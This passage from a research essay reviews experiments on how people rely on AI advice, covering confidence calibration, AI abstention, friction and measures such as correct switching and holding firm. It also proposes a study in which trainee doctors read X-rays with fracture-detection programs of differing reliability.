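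In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tried to fix this by telling participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also practiced on ten photographs, learning after each one whether their final answer was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. This time, 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognized its overconfidence. Misuse, as the researchers measured it, fell from 41 percent in the first experiment to 32 percent. But disuse rose from 73 percent to 80 percent, and the AI improved people's accuracy by 8 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the warning.

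The warning therefore mostly made people warier. They adopted the overconfident AI's advice 46 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. They came to doubt its accuracy as well as its confidence, although its accuracy had not changed. This is understandable, since they were told that the AI overstated its confidence but not which photographs it tended to get wrong. The comparison calls for some caution because it is between two experiments with separately recruited participants. Still, people in both experiments did best when the confidence score was accurate to begin with, and in that case the warning and feedback barely helped.

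These participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, but an overconfident AI still misled them.

### How much good confidence information can help

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger effect by using more extreme cases. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that got half of them right. People again answered first and then saw the AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, it was the reverse. On the other five, its confidence was medium.

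When the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its advice, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points when it did not. People tended to abandon their own correct answers for confident wrong advice and to ignore correct advice given with low confidence. On Fregosi and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which ranges from 0 to 1, people scored 0.47 with matching confidence and 0.25 without it.

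The 18-point gap probably overstates what better calibration would achieve in a real product. Fregosi and colleagues call the AI calibrated when its confidence matches whether each individual answer is right, which is a much stricter standard than being right 80 percent of the time at 80 percent confidence. An AI that met it reliably would be able to identify its own wrong answers. Participants also saw the two kinds of confidence on different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap could reflect how hard the puzzles were. But the experiment shows that people use the AI's stated confidence, and that the harm is greatest when confidence is high for wrong answers or low for right ones.

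The study also shows why a company might not want accurate confidence scores. Participants rated the usefulness of the AI's advice on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.21 when the confidence fit the answer and 2.09 when it did not, compared with 2.48 when confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. A team trying to raise perceived usefulness would therefore gain more by making its AI express high confidence than by making its confidence accurate. An AI that often and accurately reported low confidence would seem less useful, even to people it was helping to avoid mistakes.

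### Telling people what the AI cannot do

Developers can also describe a model's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in Britain, chosen to resemble the population. They rated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, some of which were melanomas. For each lesion, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

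Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. Other groups saw high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The examples made no reliable difference, whether they made the AI look good or bad. Telling people about the AI's sensitivity to small changes affected how they rated individual predictions, compared with people who had seen no examples, but had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but the researchers did not tell participants which lesions were melanomas, so participants could not learn when the AI was wrong.

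Ventura and colleagues suggest that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they read beforehand. On average, the set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variance in the gap between people's ratings of individual predictions and the AI's measured performance, while the introductions added about 3 percent. Part of that 31 percent may come from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rates the AI 70 out of 100, their ratings will be close to its accuracy on one set of cases and far from it on another, even if nobody has noticed that its accuracy differs. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variance in the ratings themselves.

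The participants only rated their trust and never made a diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure changes what people do. Still, it gives a company little reason to expect that a page about limitations will calibrate its users' trust. A general warning that the AI is sensitive to blurring is also hard to act on. Telling a patient that her own photograph is too blurred for the AI to judge would be more useful.

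### Letting the AI withhold its answer

Designers can have the AI withhold bad answers, which is called abstention, instead of asking people to detect them. If the program at the second clinic gave no answer on the 25 unusual scans in every hundred, a doctor who accepted every answer it gave would get 89.25 of the hundred right. Without abstention, she would have to recognize the unusual scans herself to do as well.

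The program needn't identify the unusual scans perfectly. Suppose it withholds an answer on 20 of the 25 unusual scans and, by mistake, on 5 of the 75 routine ones. The doctor reads those 25 scans herself and accepts the program's answers on the other 75. She then gets about 87 of the 100 right, compared with just over 81 if the program answered every time. If it withheld answers on 25 scans chosen at random, she would do slightly worse than if it answered every time.

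*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become less willing to accept an AI's advice when it sometimes gives none. In the study, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing savings. For one group, the AI gave advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and on two of the decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

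Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53 percent switched after the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38 percent when it had always given advice. Among the rest, the figure fell from 73 percent to 68 percent, which could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI was sometimes silent, and Wolczynski and colleagues think this made them more open to its advice.

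The AI that always gave advice may have lost acceptance as much as the silent one gained it, which could explain part of the effect. Each decision had two good options, and on two of the decisions the constant adviser recommended one good option to people who might already have picked the other. Such advice could irritate someone who knows about money.

The experiment also can't show that abstention prevents errors, because the AI's advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random. Switching to the AI's recommendation didn't always improve a decision either, since some people only moved from one good option to the other. An exploratory analysis did suggest that the self-rated experts accepted more advice where it would have improved their decision.

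### A deployment sequence for a fallible AI

A hospital that wanted to introduce the fracture program could put these findings together in five steps:

1. Measure how reliable the program is on each type of scan, and how accurate the doctors are without it.
2. Have the program withhold its answer on types where it does worse than they do.
3. Train the doctors on the program's real failures.
4. Add friction only where errors are costly and a doctor who looks again can detect them.
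5. Repeat the measurements after every update.

The first step, measuring reliability by type of scan, is based on reasoning, since none of the experiments compares hospitals that did this with hospitals that didn't. But the later steps are impossible without it. It also takes more scans than one might expect. A test of 200 scans at the second clinic would include about 50 unusual ones. If the program got 20 of those right, its true accuracy on unusual scans could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 54 percent. The overall average would be more precise but would hide the problem. The hospital should also choose types that someone can recognize and act on before knowing the answer, such as ribs, children's wrists or images from a portable scanner.

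The evidence partly supports withholding answers. The calculation for the second clinic shows how it can improve accuracy, and Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment suggests that confident users may welcome it. Doctors are probably closer to the self-rated experts than to the other participants, though nobody in that experiment was making medical decisions. A doctor could easily take a blank screen to mean that the program found no fracture, so the hospital would also need to have it display a clear notice that the scan has not been assessed. On an adoption dashboard, the number of accepted answers would fall by a quarter in the same month that the doctors started reading more scans correctly.

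The evidence on training is mixed. Training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. In Li and colleagues' study, feedback made people doubt the overconfident AI's good answers as well as its bad ones. The most encouraging result comes from the game with the AI called Marvin, where players learned the AI's weaknesses from immediate feedback. This suggests that doctors should practise on scans with known answers and find out straight away whether they and the program were right. The practice set should include the program's successes as well as its failures, or the doctors may conclude that it is generally bad. No experiment here tested training on the failures of one particular medical program, so these details are reasoned advice.

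Experiments support adding friction, although later results are weaker than the first. Because friction delays and can irritate users, the advice is to use it selectively. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends an extra click or a disclaimer at critical decision points. At the clinic, a 30-second wait on every scan would add 50 minutes per hundred scans and mostly delay correct answers. The hospital could instead ask a doctor to record her own reading first when a patient's wrist is tender and the program is likely to miss a small fracture. A miss could do lasting harm, and she has her own evidence to check. If she has no way to judge the answer, making her pause would irritate her without helping the patient, and the hospital would do better to order another test.

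The advice to recheck a program after updates also rests on reasoning, though there is good evidence of the danger it addresses. In the Marvin game, players did worse with a more accurate version when it introduced new errors. A hospital could run each new version on a fixed set of scans with known answers, then record the overall score and the types of scan on which the program got worse. The hospital would then have to tell the doctors and change where the program stays silent.

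## How adoption research could measure reliance against reliability

A hospital that keeps a set of scans with known answers can use it to test its doctors as well as its AI program. Each doctor records her own reading, sees the program's, and makes a final decision. The hospital can then check whether she changed her mind when she should have. Adoption researchers could collect the same two answers, before and after seeing the AI's, from the people they survey and analyze them with existing measures.

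### Two rates in place of one

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that earlier research on AI advice mostly looked for ways to make people follow more of it, under names such as trust, utilization and acceptance. They propose two rates instead:

correct switching = times the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

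holding firm = times the person keeps her own right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agree. If a doctor and the program both miss a fracture, she would have missed it without the program too, so her mistake isn't evidence that she relies on it. The researchers don't expect anyone to score 100 percent on both rates, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

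Suppose a hospital runs a campaign to raise trust in its fracture program. Afterward, the doctors switch to the program's answer in 95 percent of the cases where they should, up from 75 percent, but they keep their own answer in 10 percent of the cases where they should, down from 40 percent. The table covers the scans on which the doctors and the program disagree, both for a program more accurate than the doctors and for one equally accurate.

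| | More accurate program | Equally accurate program |
|---|---|---|
| Scans where only the program is right | 60 | 40 |
| Scans where only the doctors are right | 30 | 40 |
| Program's answers accepted before the campaign | 63 of 90 | 54 of 80 |
| Program's answers accepted after the campaign | 84 of 90 | 74 of 80 |
| Right decisions before the campaign | 57 | 46 |
| Right decisions after the campaign | 60 | 42 |

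With the more accurate program, the doctors gain 12 right answers by switching more often and lose 9 by holding firm less often, so they get 3 more right. With the equally accurate program, they gain 8 and lose 12, so they get 4 fewer right. Acceptance rises steeply in both cases. A researcher who knew only the two rates couldn't tell whether the campaign had helped, because that also depends on how many scans only the program gets right and how many only the doctors get right. This campaign helps only if the first number is more than one and a half times the second.

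The rates also measure how well the doctors tell good advice from bad. Before the campaign, they accepted 75 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice. Afterwards they accepted 95 and 90 percent, respectively, so they had become less selective even where their results improved. With the more accurate program, they get 60 scans right, as many as they would by accepting every answer.

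Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Some also saw which words had influenced the AI. With these explanations, correct switching rose from 30 to 39 percent, while holding firm stayed at about 70 percent. Average trust in the AI was almost the same with explanations (4.40 out of 7) as without (4.45), so the change would not have shown up in a trust survey.

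Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer 30 percent of the time when it was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answer whatever the advice. That they often rejected wrong advice is therefore weak evidence that they could recognize it, though the researchers interpret it that way. With explanations, the figures were 39 and 31 percent, which is better evidence that people were telling good advice from bad. But the improvement in correct switching was barely statistically significant, and people with AI advice did not do significantly better than people without it.

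### Accepting too much or accepting the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues' framework separates reliance loss from discrimination loss, which can show a hospital what to fix. They developed it partly because the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory advice. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed the AI more. But a researcher who reviews their mistakes case by case may find that most were wrong answers they accepted from the AI, which suggests they should have followed it less.

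The framework's ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the better expected result. Guo and colleagues compare her result with a baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the person. Her advantage over this baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Reliance loss is what she would lose if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. Discrimination loss is the rest of the gap between the real people's result and hers.

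Suppose 50 of the 80 disagreements with the equally accurate program are on routine scans, where the program is right 35 times, and the other 30 are on unusual scans, where it is right 5 times. Always following the program gives 40 right answers, and so does never following it. Following it only on the routine scans gives 60.

Before the campaign, the doctors accepted 54 of the AI's answers and got 46 scans right. An ideal decision-maker would have got 60 right, or about 57 if required to accept 54 answers. So the doctors lost about 3 right answers by accepting too many and about 11 by accepting the wrong ones. After the campaign, they accepted 74 answers and got 42 right, while an ideal decision-maker required to accept 74 would have got 44. They therefore lost 18 right answers, 16 by accepting too many and 2 by accepting the wrong ones.

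The hospital should have taught the doctors to recognize unusual scans before the campaign, but after it, the hospital should first get them to accept fewer of the AI's answers. The discrimination loss fell from 11 to 2 even though the doctors had become less selective, because someone who accepts nearly every answer has few chances to choose wrongly between them. A small discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that people know when to trust an AI.

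The framework can also count a missed fracture as worse than a false alarm, because it compares results by their payoff and not only by the number of right answers. But it assumes that the person ends up with either her own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a doctor who estimates a bone's age at 10 years, sees the program's estimate of 12 and settles on 11.

Researchers need people's first answers to calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' rates, but asking for those answers may change how people rely on the AI. In an experiment by Fogliato and others, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and some had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that people who answered first followed the AI closer to the ideal number of times,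 though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

### What experimenters measure now

Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results for *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, and kept 22 experimental papers. They excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people changed their answers, so the 22 are among the field's more careful work. Studies of trust in AI more often measure people's intentions.

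Even these papers differ in what they count as overreliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and another ten used an older one that counts every wrong answer a person shares with the AI, including answers the person would have given anyway. Before the campaign, the doctors followed the program's advice on 24 of the 40 scans where they had been right and it was wrong, which is 60 percent. If the doctors and the program had also both been wrong on another 10 scans, the older approach would count those too, raising overreliance to 34 of 50 scans, or 68 percent.

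The remaining two papers assess whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful. They call it "beneficial over-reliance" when a doctor replaces her own wrong answer with the program's correct one. The older approach calls the same decision appropriate reliance. Anyone comparing results across the 22 papers has to check how each one defines reliance.

The experiments also differ from ordinary work with AI. Twenty of the papers used novice participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the experiments looked at one-off interactions on questions with a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis want researchers to follow people as their reliance and the system's performance change. *The Belief Update Gate* cites recent reviews that found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

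*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a longer field study by Kahr and others, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they recognized its imperfections. Their growing trust could be good calibration or increasing complacency, and a researcher would need to know which of the AI's answers the professionals followed to tell the two apart. The paper adds that even a long study of reliance can miss whether people can still do the work without AI.

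### When is a trust score too high?

Companies find questionnaires much easier to run than experiments. Beltrão and colleagues tried to make one questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, more useful by defining when a high score is a cause for concern. People rate nine statements from 1 to 5. They classify an average of 2.30 or less as too little trust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate, and 3.61 or more as too much.

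To find these thresholds, they compared people's scores with how they described their trust. Participants chose from seven descriptions, ranging from complete distrust to complete trust. People who chose neighbouring descriptions often did not differ reliably in score, so the researchers merged the seven into four groups. The top group, labelled "I trust it completely," averaged 3.68 in the study of police facial recognition and 3.67 in the study of paying by face scan. The threshold for overtrust comes from the lower bound of the confidence interval around the top group's average.

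A confidence interval shows where a group's average probably lies, but individual scores vary much more. The published figures for the police study imply that perhaps two in five people in the top group scored below the line for overtrust, so their trust would be classed as adequate. The merging of groups causes another problem. Beltrão and colleagues consider it healthy to trust a system "mostly," but no separate group for that answer remains. If they merged it into the top group, the line for overtrust is partly based on the scores of people with healthy trust.

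Better statistics could fix both problems, but the score would still not show whether anyone's trust is miscalibrated. Only two of the nine statements are about competence, meaning how well the system does its job. The others cover risk, whether the system acts in the user's interest, and whether laws and regulations protect the user. Suppose one person gives a face scanner 5 for both competence statements and 3 for everything else, after the risk statements are reverse-scored as the scale requires. Her average is 3.44. Another person gives it 2 for competence and 4 for everything else, for an average of 3.56. Both averages fall in the scale's adequate range, though the first person thinks the scanner is excellent at its job and the second thinks it is poor. A researcher would have to test the scanner to find out which of them, if either, is right.

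The participants couldn't have known either, because they had only watched a video two to four minutes long and never used the systems. Beltrão and colleagues present the scale as a measure of people's readiness to trust before they have any experience, and say that the ranges are a starting point for interpretation. A company could use a high score in that way to decide which users to watch once they start, but the score can't replace watching them.

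Measuring distrust separately would make questionnaires more informative. A doctor can trust a program's results for wrists but distrust its results for ribs, and averaging the two would make her look indifferent. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Treating its 12 items as a single scale fitted the data poorly, and splitting them into one scale for trust and one for distrust fitted better.

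### Models that end in performance

Adoption researchers would have more reason to collect data on right and wrong answers if their models used it. The last variable in TAM is use. In 2012, Mahtab Ghazizadeh, John Lee and Linda Boyle proposed an Automation Acceptance Model that combines TAM with human factors research. Their model adds trust, the automation's compatibility with the task, and a feedback loop in which using a system changes what people think of it. For example, a doctor who sees the program make mistakes trusts it less and then uses it less.

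This is an improvement because it lets trust follow experience. But if a doctor never hears about the fractures the program missed, her trust in it and her use of it both rise, and nothing in the model marks this as a failure, since the chain still ends in use. The 2012 article argued for the model but didn't test it.

Other information systems researchers had already made performance the outcome. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) argued that a technology improves people's performance only if they use it and it fits the task. On this view, getting people to use a badly fitting system more would not improve performance. Data from more than 600 people in two companies gave the model moderate support. However, they had no objective measure of performance and relied on people's own reports of how the system affected their work. Such reports can be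 wrong, as in METR's first trial, where programmers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

In *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, also from 1995, Goodhue defended this reliance on users by arguing that they can judge how well a system fits their tasks. A survey of 259 users in nine companies strongly supported his claim. He may well have been right about the systems of the time, since a clerk could see whether a company database contained last month's sales. But users often can't see an AI's errors, so the survey doesn't settle whether they can judge how well an AI fits their tasks.

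In 2013, Andrew Burton-Jones and Camille Grange proposed studying *effective use*, which means using a system in a way that helps achieve the goals for using it. Effective use depends partly on whether the user gets a faithful picture of the world from the system and whether she acts on that picture when it is faithful. This is close to appropriate reliance. If a program misses a fracture and a doctor sends the patient home as a result, she has used the program but not used it effectively. The 2013 paper was theoretical, and later researchers tested an extended version of its theory by surveying users of business intelligence software.

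*Task AI Fit* (Ozer and Turetken, 2026) separates how well people think an AI suits a task from how well it actually does. In its model, a person's beliefs about the AI's ability and her own affect how much she trusts the AI, and trust affects how much she relies on it. The actual fit determines whether relying on it takes her further from the best decision. Her beliefs are therefore estimates of a(x) and h(x), the AI's accuracy and her own on a given case, and the model allows for errors in them.

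Of the models discussed here, this one best matches the critics' argument, but it is the least tested. Ozer and Turetken describe an experiment they have not yet run. They would also need to measure fit separately for each kind of case.

### A study that adoption researchers could run

Researchers have already done parts of such a study. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor, usually an AI. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the helpful assistants 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful ones 38 percent of the time and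 the unhelpful ones 48 percent.

In the last conversation of the first experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's answer to a question she had been unsure about. Participants switched to the right answer 76 percent of the time when they had been wrong, and gave up the right answer 82 percent of the time when they had had it. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no evidence that people could tell good arguments from bad ones. Their accuracy was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent after it.

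These experiments vary reliability and record individual decisions, which acceptance surveys don't do. But most participants were students, each experiment lasted a single session, and conversations in the first averaged little more than a minute. The experiments also used an assistant that was always wrong, unlike any product a company would keep. Adoption researchers could add varied reliability and records of individual decisions to their own surveys, and follow people for longer.

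For example, researchers could recruit 200 trainee doctors to read 40 archived X-rays with confirmed diagnoses each week for six weeks. Half the trainees would start with a program that is right 70 percent of the time, and half with one that is right 90 percent of the time. After three weeks, the researchers would swap the two groups' programs without changing how the screen looks. Both programs would make most of their errors on a kind of scan that trainees can recognize, such as children's wrists, because otherwise trainees couldn't learn when to overrule them.

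The researchers would also randomly give half of each group a more polished version of the screen, with longer and more fluent explanations that add no evidence about whether the answer is right. This would show how much presentation raises trust when reliability stays the same.

For each scan, the trainee would record her own reading, choose whether to open the program's answer, and make a final decision. Letting her choose keeps use voluntary, as it was in Davis's experiments. She would fill in a standard questionnaire about trust, usefulness and intention to use the program before the first week and after weeks one, three, four and six. It would also ask how many of 100 such scans she thinks the program would read correctly, and how many she would read correctly herself. Researchers could compare those two answers directly with the test results.

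If trust, intention and use all fell when the unreliable program replaced the reliable one, and rose after the opposite swap, the outcomes that acceptance researchers already measure would be informative about reliability, and critics would have less reason to object to them. If the polished screen raised trust about as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy did, a company could not take a high trust score as a sign of a good program. If trainees with the polished screen switched more often but held firm less often, that would be direct evidence that raising trust can cause overreliance.

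The study would need many scans because only disagreements count towards the two rates. Suppose trainees are right 75 percent of the time on their own and their errors are unrelated to the program's. In three weeks with the 90 percent program, each trainee would see about 27 scans where only the program was right and 9 where only she was. Nine scans are too few to tell whether one trainee keeps her answer when only she is right, but 200 trainees would provide about 1,800. A more reliable program would produce fewer of these scans, so researchers studying a very reliable one would need many more trainees or would have to add errors to its output.

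### Feedback, ground truth and cost

What the trainees learn about their mistakes would heavily affect whether their trust follows reliability in this study. If the researchers showed the confirmed diagnosis after every scan, they might find better calibration than any hospital would see in practice. They could give half the trainees full feedback and the other half only what a working doctor gets, such as news of a false alarm a week later. Comparing the two groups would also show a hospital whether better feedback is worth paying for.

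The researchers could test whether recording a first reading makes trainees more careful by asking for one on a randomly chosen half of the scans. If final decisions were equally accurate on the other half, recording a first reading probably did little to change behaviour. In longer studies, trainees who dislike the program may drop out, leaving the more trusting ones to answer the last questionnaire, so the researchers should compare the early scores of those who left and those who stayed.

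Using archived scans avoids the ethical problem of giving real patients a deliberately worse program, but trainees may take less care when nobody can be hurt. To study real work, researchers could follow a hospital group that installs an update at different sites on different dates, and compare sites that have it with sites that don't have it yet. They would then have to work out the correct readings themselves.

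In much real work, people check few decisions afterwards, and those few are seldom typical. If specialists review only the scans where the doctor and the program disagree, they will never find the fractures that both missed. A hospital could instead have specialists review a random sample of all scans. The sample can be small for common scans but should be larger for rare or dangerous ones. Specialists can also be wrong, so at least two should read each sampled scan, and researchers should report how often the specialists disagree.

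Researchers can sometimes use later results in place of a correct answer to judge whether an AI's recommendation was good. For websites where people search for a home by talking to an AI, Nkoom (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, suggests tracking both how often people act on a recommendation and how well the home matched their wishes once they had seen it. Frequent acceptance followed by poor matches would be a sign of overreliance. Redfin, one such site, reported that users of its conversational search were 47 percent more likely to request a tour, which an adoption dashboard would show as a success.

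The proposal is inexpensive and sensible, but no one has tested it. Buyers may also be disappointed because their wishes changed or because few good homes were for sale. Since buyers visit only the homes they accepted, the measure can't detect good homes they wrongly rejected, so a company using it would see some overreliance but almost no underreliance.

Reliance is even harder to measure when the AI gives open-ended answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that most experiments use AI systems that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject. A doctor who asks a chatbot to draft a discharge letter may keep most of it, correct a dose and rewrite a paragraph for tone, so it makes little sense to ask whether she accepted the letter.

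Researchers could break the letter into checkable statements, such as each drug, dose and appointment. They could plant a few errors and count how many remain in the final version, as well as how many correct statements the doctor needlessly changed. These counts would serve much the same purpose as Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. But they work only for facts, because researchers can't plant an error in advice about, for example, whether to apologize to a friend and be sure that it is an error.

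The trainees in the proposed study would make 48,000 readings, which would take 800 hours at a minute each. That is a lot of time compared with a survey, but modest for a hospital group about to buy a program for hundreds of doctors. A newer version of the program might be on sale before the results came out. The hospital group would then have to measure the new version's accuracy, but it could still use what it had learned about whether its doctors' trust follows accuracy.

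An employer with no budget for a study could add a question to its staff survey asking how often the AI is wrong, and compare the answers with the AI's test results. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life. Assistants that had been right in all of the first four conversations scored 4.1 out of 7, and those that had been right in only half scored 3.9. Ratings of how often the assistant had been wrong differed more, at 3.0 and 4.6. Those participants had received feedback after every conversation, so employees who seldom learn of an AI's mistakes may answer less accurately, but the employer would still learn how far off their estimates are.
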